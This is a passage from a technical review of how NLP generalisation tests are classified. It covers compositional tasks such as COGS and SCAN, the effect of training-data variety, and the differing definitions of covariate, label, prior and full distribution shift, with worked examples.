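Jabbar and colleagues went further in 2025. By Moisio and colleagues' account, they called the difference between the lexical and the new-pattern tasks fundamental and argued that the "on the table" task is ill-posed. They had three findings in support:

- A lexical task became harder when the test word no longer occurred in the same surroundings as other words of its class.
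- The "on the table" task became easier when some of the test sentences went into the training data.
- Pretrained language models, which had met the structure before but not the COGS test sentences, had no trouble with the task.

Moisio and colleagues reply that these findings show only that the task is hard. They also object to the definition because it implies that no model could ever be expected to handle a new structure, even though people regularly handle new structures. For example, a reader can follow a sentence with a long, elaborate subject even if the subject's exact structure is new to them.

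The first finding arguably counts against a fundamental difference, because it means a lexical task can be made difficult too. The third explains why pretrained models succeed, but does not show what a model could learn from the COGS data alone.

### Variety in the training data

Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) had already argued in *ReCOGS* that incidental details of the formulas strongly affect COGS scores. Phrases such as "on the plate" always come late in the training sentences, so a model never sees one attached to a low-numbered word like x1. When Wu and colleagues added filler words such as "um" and moved some phrases to the front of the sentence, accuracy on the "on the table" task rose from 0% to 20.5%. It reached 24.7% in another version, where they added phrases such as "a man painting the spaceship" to both subjects and objects.

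Moisio and colleagues suspected that word positions did not explain this second gain. They repeated the experiment and got 32.0% accuracy. When they removed the new phrases from the objects but kept them in the subjects, accuracy fell to 0.2%. Since the test concerns subjects, accuracy should have stayed about the same if word positions explained the gain.

Their explanation is type diversity, the number of ways to build a given kind of phrase. COGS has hundreds of nouns but only three ways to build a noun phrase: a name, a simple phrase like "a cat", and a longer one like "a cat on a mat". If a model sees many kinds of noun phrase as both subject and object, it has more evidence for treating all noun phrases as interchangeable. To test this, they added new kinds of noun phrase step by step and never showed the model "on the table" in a subject.

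| Training data (each row keeps the additions above it) | Accuracy on "on the table" in subjects |
|---|---|
| Original kinds of noun phrase | 1.7% |
| "A dog eating a bone", in subjects | 6.2% |
| The same kind of phrase in objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

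The first row includes extra sentences to match the size of the largest training set, so the amount of training data does not explain the rise. Tenses add no variety to noun phrases, and as predicted they made little difference. Results varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 18 points in the relative-clause row, so the size of any single step is uncertain, but the overall trend is clear.

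The same researchers built 120 versions of SCAN with different amounts of variety. One gap in the test concerned a new verb, and two concerned new phrase patterns. Accuracy rose from about 0–3% to 60–90% on all three as the relevant kind of variety increased. With comparable variety, new phrase patterns were no harder than new words.

This is good evidence that the near-zero scores on COGS came largely from its training data rather than from a fixed limit of Transformers. It also weakens the strict definition of fairness. The training data still lacked the necessary entry in the imaginary lookup table, so the task was still unfair by that definition, yet the models scored 92.4%. A defender of the definition could reply that a test is only worth running when success is guaranteed to be possible, but that is a much weaker claim than calling the task ill-posed.

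The 92.4% figure depends on artificial phrases with invented words, without which the models reached 73.3%. It also covers only one of the three new-pattern gaps in COGS. Moisio and colleagues left out the other two, which involve nesting, because the answers contain variable names that never occur in training.

They had less success with SLOG, a 2023 extension of COGS that focuses on new sentence patterns. More variety, along with some changes to the notation, raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%. For relative clauses in subjects, more varied noun phrases raised accuracy only from 0% to 1.8%. It is uncertain how well the explanation applies to other datasets, particularly as models do not always rank in the same order on different compositional benchmarks.

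Variety in the training data also complicates measuring how compositional a test is. In 2020, Keysers and colleagues proposed compound divergence, which measures how much the combinations of elements differ between training and test data. On their CFQ dataset, accuracy fell as divergence rose. In the SCAN variants, accuracy rose with divergence, because adding new kinds of phrase to the training data raises both. Higher divergence therefore does not always mean a harder test.

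### Structural generalisation with the evidence removed

Researchers can control training data just as closely in a test of form. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) used the agreement problem from the donkey sentence. In most English sentences the subject is also the noun nearest the verb, so a learner could infer either that the verb agrees with the subject or that it agrees with the nearest noun. Only sentences with another noun between the subject and the verb show which rule is right.

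The researchers trained small language models from scratch in two stages. In the first, each model learned from Wikipedia text in English, German, Russian or Japanese. For one group of models, half of this text consisted of sentences that help reveal the correct rule, including deeply nested ones. For the other group, the researchers removed all such sentences. In the second stage, they kept most of each model's parameters fixed and trained it on English text without the revealing sentences. They then presented pairs of English sentences that differed in the verb and counted how often the model preferred the grammatical one, which would be 50% of the time by guessing.

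| First-stage language | Accuracy without evidence | Accuracy with evidence | Gain | Gain with no shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.04% | 61.49% | 5.45 | 0.79 |
| German | 52.83% | 54.52% | 1.69 | 0.77 |
| Russian | 51.07% | 52.11% | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 51.24% | 51.77% | 0.53 | −0.26 |

The models did little better than chance without the revealing sentences. Adding those sentences improved the results, but even the English model was still far from applying the rule reliably. These figures come from artificial test sentences. On a smaller set of natural sentences, the English gain was larger, at 8.53 points, but the results for the other three languages were too uncertain to show any effect.

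The last column comes from a follow-up in which the researchers gave every word or word fragment a new identity in the second stage. For the English model, the grammar stayed the same but the vocabulary was entirely new, and the model's gain almost disappeared. With 1,000 shared items, the gain returned to 5.76 points. The model had probably learned something reusable about agreement, but it needed some familiar words to apply it.

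The English row is a clear case of syntactic generalisation. The other rows also involve generalisation across languages, so a labeller could assign them to either type. The models were small and trained on 50 million words and word fragments per stage, and the figures don't show how well current language models handle agreement.

### Can compositionality be tested in a language model?

Hupkes and colleagues knew of few systematic attempts to test compositionality in language models, and they left open whether and how it can be done. In SCAN, commands and actions have separate vocabularies, so anyone can check the answer. A language model, by contrast, continues text with more text, so form and meaning share one space and the meaning never appears separately.

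Suppose a prompt explains that "to dax" is to jump backwards, and the model continues, "The children daxed over the fence twice." The form "daxed" is evidence of morphological generalisation. The sentence also makes sense, but that is weak evidence that the model has correctly combined the meanings of "dax", "over the fence" and "twice", since it could write the sentence just by knowing how English verbs usually behave. Hupkes and colleagues mention a similar trial with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in which the researchers judged the sentences by reading them.

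Later work gets round the problem in practice by asking the language model to answer in a second notation. The pretrained models that Jabbar and colleagues tested on COGS had to produce logical formulas, so there was again a separate output with a right answer. But it is much harder to show that the input was new to a pretrained model. Ordinary text is full of subjects like "the cake on the table", so a pretrained model's success on COGS does not show that it generalised from objects to subjects. Kim and Linzen generated all their training data themselves, which let them guarantee that their test combinations never occurred in it.

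Other researchers look inside the model. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, studied a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 12. They examined sentences in which a word stands far from where it is understood, as "what" does in "What did the student read?". They transferred part of the model's internal state from one type of sentence to another and checked whether its next-word predictions changed accordingly. The results suggest that the model partly shares a mechanism between questions and statements such as "The book, the author read", though the effect varied with the words involved. This is again evidence about structure. On composition, Moisio and colleagues cite studies that found compositional representations inside Transformers, and others in which these representations did not lead to compositional behaviour.

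Researchers can therefore test compositional behaviour in a language model if they specify a separate output, but nobody has yet shown how to measure it from ordinary text continuation. They would also have to remove the target structure from the pretraining text for the test to be convincing, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did for agreement, and then ask the model for meanings.

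## How do covariate, label, full and assumed shifts differ?

The taxonomy's shift-type axis classifies experiments by which factors of the data distribution differ between the training and test data. The distribution has two factors, p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), where p(x) describes the inputs and p(y|x) describes the task. In COGS, for example, Kim and Linzen changed p(x) by testing the model on new kinds of sentence, but kept p(y|x), the rule that turns a sentence into a formula, the same.

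### Four cases from two factors

Each factor can stay the same or change, which gives four combinations. In the table, "tr" stands for training and "tst" for test.

| | p(y_tr\|x_tr) = p(y_tst\|x_tst) | p(y_tr\|x_tr) ≠ p(y_tst\|x_tst) |
|---|---|---|
| **p(x_tr) = p(x_tst)** | No shift | Label shift |
| **p(x_tr) ≠ p(x_tst)** | Covariate shift | Full shift |

When p(x) and p(y|x) are both the same in the two data sets, so is p(x, y), and the test is i.i.d. In an out-of-distribution test at least one of them differs, so covariate, label and full shift cover every out-of-distribution case. The same definitions apply to any other pair of data sets, such as pretraining and finetuning data.

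"Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. Hupkes and colleagues give HANS and COGS as examples of covariate shift and describe it as the easiest shift to handle without further training. It also makes for a clear test, because the same rule is correct for the data on both sides of the shift, so a model that has learned the rule should pass.

In a label shift, the inputs are distributed the same way in both data sets, but their correct outputs change. This can happen when different people label the data, time passes or the domain changes. It also happens when the task changes, since a sentence that counts as "negative" in a sentiment task may count as "positive" in a toxicity task. In the most extreme cases the outputs are new, as when a model that has learned to predict words must label them as nouns or verbs.

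Researchers seldom test a model directly under a label shift. If an input has one correct label in training and a different one in testing, it is unclear what a model that generalises well should answer.

A full shift changes both factors. Hupkes and colleagues' examples include adapting a translation system to new language pairs, and a 2020 experiment by Papadimitriou and Jurafsky on whether pretraining a model on music affects how it learns language afterwards. Full shifts are also common in language modelling, where the input is the text so far and the output is the next word, because different text usually has different continuations too.

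### "It doesn't run"

Hupkes and colleagues illustrate label shift with the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. As an invented example, suppose the phrase makes up 2% of the inputs in both a software review set and a mascara review set, and the two sets are otherwise alike.

| | Software reviews (training) | Mascara reviews (test) |
|---|---|---|
| p("it doesn't run") | 0.02 | 0.02 |
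| p(negative \| "it doesn't run") | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The phrase is equally common in both sets, but its usual label is reversed. A model that has learned to label the phrase "negative" will be right 95% of the time on software and 5% of the time on mascara.

Now suppose the researcher puts a tag in front of every review. "Software: it doesn't run" and "mascara: it doesn't run" are then different inputs. The first is negative 95% of the time and the second 5% of the time, whichever data set they appear in. The tags therefore turn the label shift into a covariate shift. p(y|x) no longer changes, but p(x) does, because the software version has a probability of 0.02 in training and zero in testing, while the mascara version has a probability of zero in training and 0.02 in testing.

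This doesn't help a model trained without the mascara tag, because it couldn't have learned what the tag means. It needs training examples of both kinds of review. If the training and test data each contain equal numbers of software and mascara reviews, the phrase is negative half the time overall, and without tags no model can get more than 50% of these cases right. With tags, 95% is possible. The two distributions also match, so no shift remains. If the test data contained only mascara reviews, there would still be a covariate shift, but training would have included the mascara tag.

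One common remedy for label shift is to add a prompt that identifies the task. "Is this comment toxic?" followed by a comment is a different input from "Is this comment positive?" followed by the same comment, so the two can have different answers without contradiction. The other common remedy is to train the model further on the new task, adding parameters for any new labels.

The two sets of reviews in the example are unrealistically alike. Real mascara reviews mention eyelashes and real software reviews mention crashes, so p(x) would also change, making this a full shift under the formulas. Hupkes and colleagues use the phrase as an example of label shift. But they also say they assume a covariate shift when the domain changes and the task stays the same, unless a paper specifies otherwise, though they recognise that such a change can affect the labels too. An experiment that trains on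 software reviews and tests on mascara reviews could therefore count as any of the three formal shifts, depending on whether a labeller follows the formulas, the example or the default assumption.

### Multiple and assumed shifts

The axis has two more values, "multiple" and "assumed", which do not describe a way for two distributions to differ.

In their review, Hupkes and colleagues use the value "multiple" for any experiment that involves more than one shift, whether it combines a label shift with a covariate shift or involves two covariate shifts. For example, researchers might compare several pretraining methods to see which works best for a model that they will finetune on film reviews and test on reviews of ovens. They are studying one shift between pretraining and finetuning and another between finetuning and testing. An evaluation card lets authors record each shift separately.

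"Assumed" describes the evidence for a shift, and it applies when researchers have neither checked the shift nor cited grounds for it. Some rely on general knowledge of language. Others have no access to the training data, as is the case for many models tested on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Others have the data but publish no extensive analysis of it, and Hupkes and colleagues give the original GPT-3 paper as an example. In any of these cases, the real shift might be covariate, label or full, or there might be none. The GenBench website says the project includes the "assumed" label "hopefully temporarily".

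The taxonomy would arguably be clearer if it recorded the kind of shift and the evidence for it separately. An experiment with two unchecked shifts fits both "multiple" and "assumed", and when an unchecked shift is probably covariate, the label "assumed" doesn't record that.

The boundary between "covariate" and "assumed" is also somewhat blurred. Hupkes and colleagues accept a shift as established if a study's authors have verified it or if it is well grounded in earlier research. As an example of the latter, they write that "it is commonly assumed that switching between domains constitutes a covariate shift". A study that moves from news to tweets can therefore be labelled "covariate" on the basis of a widely shared assumption.

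### What other researchers mean by "label shift"

Much of machine learning uses "label shift" differently, to mean that the labels become more or less common while the inputs that go with each label stay the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give the example of a model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. They train it in August, when 0.1% of the patients have pneumonia. In January, it predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients. The disease has become more common but still looks the same on an X-ray.

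Here it is more natural to split the data distribution the other way round:

p(x, y) = p(y) · p(x|y)

The factor p(y) is how common each label is, and p(x|y) is how probable each input is for a given label. In the pneumonia example, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. Lipton and colleagues call this "label shift". It is called prior shift here because statisticians call p(y) the prior probability of a label.

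Both ways of factorising p(x, y) are mathematically valid, but they suit different causal relationships between input and label. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres et al., 2012) uses p(x) · p(y|x) for problems where the input determines the label, such as detecting credit card fraud from a customer's behaviour. It uses p(y) · p(x|y) where the label produces the input, such as diagnosing a disease from the symptoms it causes. In this scheme, covariate shift can occur only in the first kind of problem and prior shift only in the second.

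Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote their paper because the terminology was already inconsistent, which they said made the literature hard to search. For example, most researchers required p(y|x) to stay the same under "covariate shift", but one paper defined the term as a change in p(y|x). Moreno-Torres and colleagues recommended the name "concept shift" for what the taxonomy calls label shift, and Hupkes and colleagues mention that name as an alternative.

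Prior shift has even more names. *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation* (2024) traces "prior probability shift" to Storkey, who published a chapter on the subject in 2009, and lists "target shift" and "label shift" as synonyms. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) gives another synonym, "global drift".

Terminology still varies in recent work. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) use "label shift" as Lipton and colleagues do and call a change in p(y|x) "outcome shift".

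| What changes | What stays the same | Hupkes and colleagues | Moreno-Torres and colleagues | Pfohl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(x) | p(y\|x) | Covariate shift | Covariate shift | Covariate shift |
| p(y\|x) | p(x) | **Label shift** | Concept shift | Outcome shift |
| p(y) | p(x\|y) | No name | Prior probability shift | **Label shift** |
| p(x\|y) | p(y) | No name | Concept shift | Presentation shift |
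| p(x) and p(y\|x) | Neither | Full shift | No name | Complex shift |

The taxonomy calls a change in p(y|x) a "label shift", but this usage is not universal even in language research. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis from the same field, calls it "concept-shift". So does *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), which gives the example of two newspapers that receive the same articles. They might disagree about which are local news and which are world news because they are in different places.

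"Label shift" can reasonably mean a change in how common the labels are or a change in which label an input gets. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) uses the first meaning, defining label shift as a change in p(y) with p(x|y) preserved. Someone who finds the term in the GenBench database and then looks for a correction method could therefore easily pick one for a different problem.

### When toxic comments become more common

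The taxonomy has no value for prior shift, so a prior shift has to go under one of the other values. Another invented example shows which one. A certain insult occurs in 40% of toxic comments and 5% of harmless ones. In the training data, 10% of comments are toxic. After a heated election the share rises to 50%, but the toxic comments are of the same kinds as before, and so are the harmless ones. The counts per 1,000 comments are as follows.

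| | Training data | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments with the insult | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless comments with the insult | 45 | 25 |
| All comments with the insult | 85 | 225 |
| p(insult) | 0.085 | 0.225 |
| p(toxic \| insult) | 40 / 85 = 0.47 | 200 / 225 = 0.89 |

If the input x is whether the comment contains the insult, both p(x) and p(y|x) have changed, which is a full shift under the taxonomy's definitions.

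That label hides how orderly the change is. One number has moved, the share of toxic comments, and p(x|y) is the same as before. Someone who knows this can work out the new share q without labelling a single new comment, by counting how many contain the insult:

0.40 · q + 0.05 · (1 − q) = 0.225

The solution is q = 0.5. Lipton and colleagues' method works on the same principle but uses a trained classifier's predictions instead of a single word. It requires that p(x|y) has stayed the same and that every label in the new data occurs in the training data. The classifier's outputs must also differ enough between labels for the equations to have a unique solution. In the single-word example, this means the insult must be more common in one class than in the other.

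In the training data, even comments with the insult are more often harmless than toxic, so the best rule is to call every comment harmless. This rule is right for 90% of the training comments but only 50% of the new ones. If we know that half of the new comments are toxic (q = 0.5), the best rule is to call a comment toxic if it contains the insult, which is right for 67.5% of the new comments.

The usual correction for covariate shift would not have helped. It weights each training example by p(x) in the new data divided by p(x) in the old data, so comments with the insult would count about 2.6 times as much (0.225 / 0.085). But p(toxic | insult) would still be 0.47, so the model would still classify every comment as harmless. Estimating the share of toxic comments in the new data from the reweighted data would also give 16%, when the true figure is 50%.

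Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered shifts in which both factors change "impossible to solve", but they would classify cases like this one as prior shifts instead. The taxonomy's "full shift" includes both kinds, so you can't tell from the label whether a simple correction is available.

The type of shift also depends on what counts as the input. Suppose x is the whole comment instead of one word in it, and any given comment always gets the same label. Then p(toxic | x) is 0 or 1 for each comment and stays the same after the election. Only the frequencies of the comments change, so by the formulas this is a covariate shift. If readers disagree about some comments, so that the same text is labelled toxic in some cases and harmless in others, it becomes a full shift again.

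The same thing happens with HANS. Hupkes and colleagues call it a covariate shift, which is right if x is a complete pair of sentences, because the correct answer for a given pair is the same in any data set. But suppose x is only whether all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. Among pairs with this property, the second sentence follows from the first 89% of the time in the MNLI training data and 50% of the time in HANS. A model that looks only at word overlap therefore faces a change in p(y|x) as well. This change helps explain why the model fails, but the label "covariate" does not convey it.

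### Can anyone observe the shift?

The formulas compare p(y|x) in two data sets, and for text this comparison is often impossible. A conditional probability is a ratio:

p(y|x) = p(x, y) / p(x)

If an input never occurs in the training data, the ratio for that input is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) both call this a key flaw in existing theory about changes in p(y|x). The theory typically measures such a change by averaging the difference between training and test labels over a set of inputs. For test inputs that cannot occur in training, the training label could be anything, so the average has no definite value either.

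Some fields avoid the problem by assumption. In causal inference, for example, researchers often require every relevant kind of case to have some chance of occurring in both groups. Many generalisation tests can't adopt that rule, because they exist to find out what a model does with inputs that the training data exclude. English training data contain no labels for Japanese sentences, so whether a move from English to Japanese is a covariate shift or a full shift partly depends on how the task is described.

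Artificial data are an exception because their labels come from a known rule, unlike those of film reviews. Kim and Linzen excluded "The baby liked the hedgehog" from the COGS training data, but they wrote the rule that gives every sentence its formula. They know what the label would have been, so they can say with confidence that p(y|x) stayed the same.

It is hard to check for a change in p(y|x) even when the same inputs are possible in both data sets. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) proves this for inputs that vary continuously, such as measurements. If a statistical test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time when p(y|x) is the same in both data sets, whatever the distributions look like, then it also detects a real difference at most 5% of the time. This is no better than ignoring the data and raising the alarm at random. A test can do better only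 if researchers make further assumptions, for instance that similar inputs have similar labels.

The theorem does not apply directly to text, because text consists of separate words. According to *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021), which deals with a closely related problem, a valid test can detect some differences when the same input value occurs repeatedly. An evaluator could compare the labels of a short phrase such as "it doesn't run" in two sets of reviews. But testing remains hard when repeats are extremely rare, and most sentences longer than a few words occur only once in a data set.

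Grouping inputs, for example by putting all comments that contain a certain word together, provides enough repeats to compare, but it can also change how the shift is classified. In the toxic-comment example, grouping by the insult changed the classification from covariate shift to full shift.

Some evidence suggests that covariate shift is a poor default assumption, at least outside language. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* examined natural shifts in five tabular data sets, using 86,000 model configurations, and found that changes in p(y|x) were the most prevalent, although benchmarks tend to concentrate on covariate shift. This may not carry over to text, because a review usually contains most of what a reader needs to judge its sentiment, whereas a table with a dozen columns leaves out a lot that could affect the outcome. Still, the finding is a reason to be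 careful about assuming that a new domain with the same task means a covariate shift.

### The authors' reply

Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that p(x), p(y) and p(y|x) are clear in theory, but that with natural data researchers can seldom measure how much two distributions really differ. They also concede that training and test data are arguably almost always different, but they do not consider this observation useful for characterising experiments. They therefore draw the distinctions they consider useful and do not try to recover the unknown "true" differences.

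According to GenBench's FAQ, there is probably always a covariate shift between pretraining and finetuning data, since random samples from the two would never look the same. But if the project marked it every time, the label would no longer pick out experiments where researchers made the data different on purpose. The project also ignores a difference in BERT's data, where the pretraining sentences contain special symbols in place of hidden words and the finetuning sentences do not. Strictly speaking, this is a covariate shift, but the project compares the sentences themselves instead.

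This is a sensible way to organise a database, because a label that applied to every experiment would be useless for searching, and researchers generally know what they set out to vary. But the shift type often describes the design of an experiment more reliably than it describes the data. If a study of natural text is labelled "covariate shift", the label is best read as meaning that the researchers changed the inputs and meant to keep the task the same.

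That is enough to find comparable studies but not to choose a correction, as the toxic comments example shows. Repairing a model requires evidence about which probabilities changed, either from labelled examples of the new data or from a well-founded assumption about what stayed the same.

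## Where does the shift come from, and between which stages does it fall?

The shift type describes how two distributions differ. The taxonomy's last two axes, source and locus, describe how the researchers obtained that difference and which stages of a model's development it separates. The source shows how much control they had over the data, which limits what they can conclude. The locus shows which part of the training process they tested.

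### Describing a split with a property and a rule

Hupkes and colleagues treat all the data in an experiment as one pool with a base distribution:

p(x_base, y_base, τ)

Here x and y are inputs and outputs as before, and the Greek letter τ (tau) stands for the property of interest, such as the length of a sentence. Nobody observes the base distribution directly. A partition rule f takes an example's τ and returns true or false, and each stage has its own rule:

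p(x_tr, y_tr) = p(x_base, y_base | f_train(τ) = true)

p(x_tst, y_tst) = p(x_base, y_base | f_test(τ) = true)

The training distribution is the base distribution restricted to examples that satisfy the training rule. A third rule restricts the pretraining data in the same way.

Suppose a researcher wants to put all long sentences in the test set. The corpus has 10,000 sentences, of which 1,000 are longer than 30 words. The property τ is the number of words, and the rules are:

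f_train(τ) = true if τ ≤ 30, and false otherwise

f_test(τ) = true if τ > 30, and false otherwise

A 12-word sentence that occurs five times in the corpus has a probability of 0.0005 in the base distribution, about 0.00056 in training (5 / 9,000) and zero in testing. A 40-word sentence that occurs once has a probability of 0.0001 in the base distribution, zero in training and 0.001 in testing.

The split changes p(x) but not p(y|x), so it is a covariate shift by construction. A sentence's words determine its length, so once x is known, knowing that τ is above 30 adds no information about y. If τ is something the text doesn't determine, such as who labelled it, p(y|x) may change too, because two annotators may label the same sentence differently.

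A random split fits the same scheme. The researcher gives each sentence a random number from 1 to 10 and tests on those numbered 10. The number is independent of x and y, so the training and test sets both keep the base distribution and the test is i.i.d.

The property can also be harder to see than length. Hupkes and colleagues mention when a text was written, which a reader usually can't tell from a sentence, and how quickly a particular model learned an example during training.

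### The four sources

| Source | Do the researchers control the data? | Do they control the split? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally occurring | No | No | News from two periods |
| Partitioned natural | No | Yes | Long sentences kept for testing |
| Generated shift | On one side | Through the side they construct | MNLI for training, HANS for testing |
| Fully generated | Yes | Yes | COGS |

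**Naturally occurring shifts** resemble the changes a model meets in use. When Lazaridou and colleagues found that a language model was worse at predicting later news, the result applied directly to anyone running an older model. But many things change at once in such shifts, so the researchers had to break the results down afterwards. Performance fell fastest on names and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. In the larger news collection, about 27% of the distinct words in each month had never occurred in the training period. These breakdowns show where the model struggled, but not how it would have done if only the names had changed.

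Hupkes and colleagues list this study under naturally occurring shifts, although Lazaridou and colleagues chose the cut-off date and used time stamps to divide each collection, so in the notation above they defined f themselves. The label seems to depend on whether the dividing line is natural. Publication date counts as natural, while sentence length and grammatical complexity do not. That is a judgement about τ, so the table's column on control is only a rough guide.

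A corpus still counts as naturally occurring after researchers clean it, unless the cleaning serves the generalisation test. According to GenBench's FAQ, removing noisy examples doesn't change the label, but removing every sentence with a negation in order to test negation does.

**Partitioned natural data** let researchers vary a chosen property while keeping real text, but other properties may change with it. Søgaard and colleagues split their data by length, putting roughly the longest 10% of texts in the test set. On two of their seven tasks, predicting emojis and classifying news headlines, the models did better on the long texts than on a random split, probably because longer texts gave them more information. Compared with guessing, the models cut error on emojis by 19.6% on the long texts and 12.5% on the random split. On headlines, they cut it by 72.0% and 68.1%.

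In some splits, the τ of one example depends on all the others. *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation* (2023) is an example. Its benchmark uses 300,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, and whether a sentence belongs in the test set depends on how the words and their combinations are distributed across the whole split.

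Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, took τ from the model itself. They finetuned BERT and three similar models to detect hate speech and extracted each model's internal representations of the posts. They grouped posts with similar representations into clusters and moved whole clusters into the test set. They kept the label proportions equal in the training and test sets, so a change in the frequency of hate speech could not explain the results.

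On a collection of Reddit posts, the models had F1 scores of about 82% for hateful posts on random splits, but mostly between 0 and 25% on the harsher of two cluster splits. Inadequate training data could have caused this drop, so the researchers tested that explanation on a second dataset. There, models trained on the cluster split did about as well as usual on a separate test set from the original distribution, which means they had learned the task but failed on posts from the clusters left out of training.

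No visible property, such as length or the number of rare words, clearly explained the drop in both datasets. A developer would therefore learn that a model has blind spots but not what they are. Züfle and colleagues also advise against treating the scores as typical, because their splits probably underestimate performance in real use.

**Generated shifts** are better for finding the cause of a failure. With HANS, McCoy and colleagues could identify the rules of thumb that BERT was following. But sentences from a few templates don't show how often such errors would occur in ordinary text.

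Researchers usually construct the test data, but they can construct the training data instead. *Learning Music Helps You Read* (Papadimitriou, 2020) trained recurrent networks on music or Java code and tested them on human language. Both kinds of training improved the networks' performance, although the training and test data shared no vocabulary. Music and code differ from language in many ways, so the experiments also included two artificial languages of paired symbols, only one of which had a recursive structure.

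Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used this kind of control to study transformers. Brackets must nest properly in one of their artificial languages, as in `([{}])`, but may cross in another, as in `([{])}`. The two languages have the same number of symbols and the same distribution of nesting depths, so if one prepares a model better for English, the likely reason is that only one allows crossing brackets. Natural corpora differ in several ways at once, which makes it harder to attribute an effect to a single feature.

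**Fully generated data** give researchers the most control. In the COGS example with the hedgehog, τ is whether "hedgehog" occurs as an object. Because Kim and Linzen controlled both the sentences and the answers, the result is strong evidence about one ability under stated conditions but weak evidence about how a translation system or chatbot performs in use. This category also includes very narrow selections from natural text.

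The notation is more useful for some sources than for others. For a split by length, τ and f specify exactly how to reproduce the experiment. For MNLI and HANS, the only property that fully separates the two is which dataset an example came from, and writing that as τ adds nothing because any two datasets differ in that way.

### Do artificial splits predict performance on new text?

Researchers sometimes use an artificial split to estimate how a model will do on new data they don't have. Søgaard and colleagues compared such estimates with scores on fresh samples, using random, length-based and adversarial splits. An adversarial split puts a group of similar examples in the test set so that it differs as much as possible from the training data. Across seven tasks, the mean squared error of the estimates was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for length-based and 0.011 for adversarial.

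*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) found the opposite for a different task, dividing words into their meaningful parts, across 19 languages and four kinds of model. Random splits gave more reliable estimates when the new test words were a random sample, while adversarial splits made the models look worse than they were. When the new words were an adversarial sample, adversarial splits gave closer estimates, with an average gap of 0.09 in F1 score compared with 0.15 for random splits.

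The two studies are compatible. A split gives a good estimate if its test set differs from the training data about as much as the new data will. Fresh tweets or another newspaper differ from the training data more than a random test set does, but a random sample of words from the same source does not. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of research on evaluation, similarly concludes that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

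### From starting parameters to answers

The locus axis requires a description of how a model comes about. Pretraining adjusts a set of initial parameters, usually random numbers, and training or finetuning adjusts them again. The finished model then assigns probabilities to the possible outputs for each test input. Hupkes and colleagues write these steps as three modelling distributions:

Pretraining: p(θ̂ | X_ptr, Y_ptr, φ_pr, θ₀)

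Training: p(θ* | X_tr, Y_tr, φ_tr, θ̂)

Model: p(Y_tst | X_tst, θ*)

The symbol θ₀ stands for the initial parameters, θ̂ for the parameters after pretraining, and θ* for the final parameters. X and Y are the inputs and outputs at each stage, and φ stands for the settings, such as the number of passes through the data.

The first two steps are distributions because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. Two runs with the same data and settings can produce models that behave differently, as when similar BERT models varied widely in their HANS scores.

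A model trained from scratch has no pretraining data, so the first step doesn't apply. With prompting, there is no middle step and θ* equals θ̂, even if the prompt contains worked examples.

| Locus | Where the data differ | What the experiment can test |
|---|---|---|
| Train–test | Training and test data | One trained model, or the procedure that produced it |
| Finetune train–test | Finetuning and test data | Usually the finetuning procedure |
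| Pretrain–train | Pretraining and finetuning data | The pretraining procedure |
| Pretrain–test | Pretraining and test data | Usually one pretrained model |
| Multiple loci | Pretraining and finetuning data, and finetuning and test data | Pretraining and finetuning together |

### Experiments with one training stage

Lake and Baroni's SCAN experiment has a **train–test** locus. They compared many networks trained from scratch, so they were testing training procedures. Other researchers examine a single finished model. Many studies of grammar, for example, used a language model that Gulordava and colleagues released in 2018. Such a study can show that this model handles a certain construction, but not that another model trained in the same way would.

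An experiment with a **pretrain–test** locus can look almost identical to a train–test one. Researchers usually prompt a pretrained model to do a task, as in the tests of GPT-4o on MNLI and HANS. Pretraining has a general-purpose objective, such as predicting the next word, whereas the networks in the SCAN experiment were trained on the task itself. Researchers also tend to know less about the data. Hupkes and colleagues note that train–test studies almost always consider how the training and test data are related, while pretrain–test studies often just assume a shift.

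Under GenBench's rule, the locus is train–test whenever the evaluation task is the same as the pretraining task. Lazaridou and colleagues' main experiment counts as train–test because its model was both trained and tested on predicting words. If they had prompted the same model to say whether each article was about sport, the locus would have been pretrain–test.

A less common form of pretrain–test experiment includes finetuning. The finetuning data come from the same distribution as the pretraining data, but the test data do not, so the only shift is between pretraining and testing.

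### Experiments that test finetuning

Züfle and colleagues marked the locus as **finetune train–test** on the evaluation card in their paper. The models were already pretrained, and the researchers created a difference between the finetuning and test posts.

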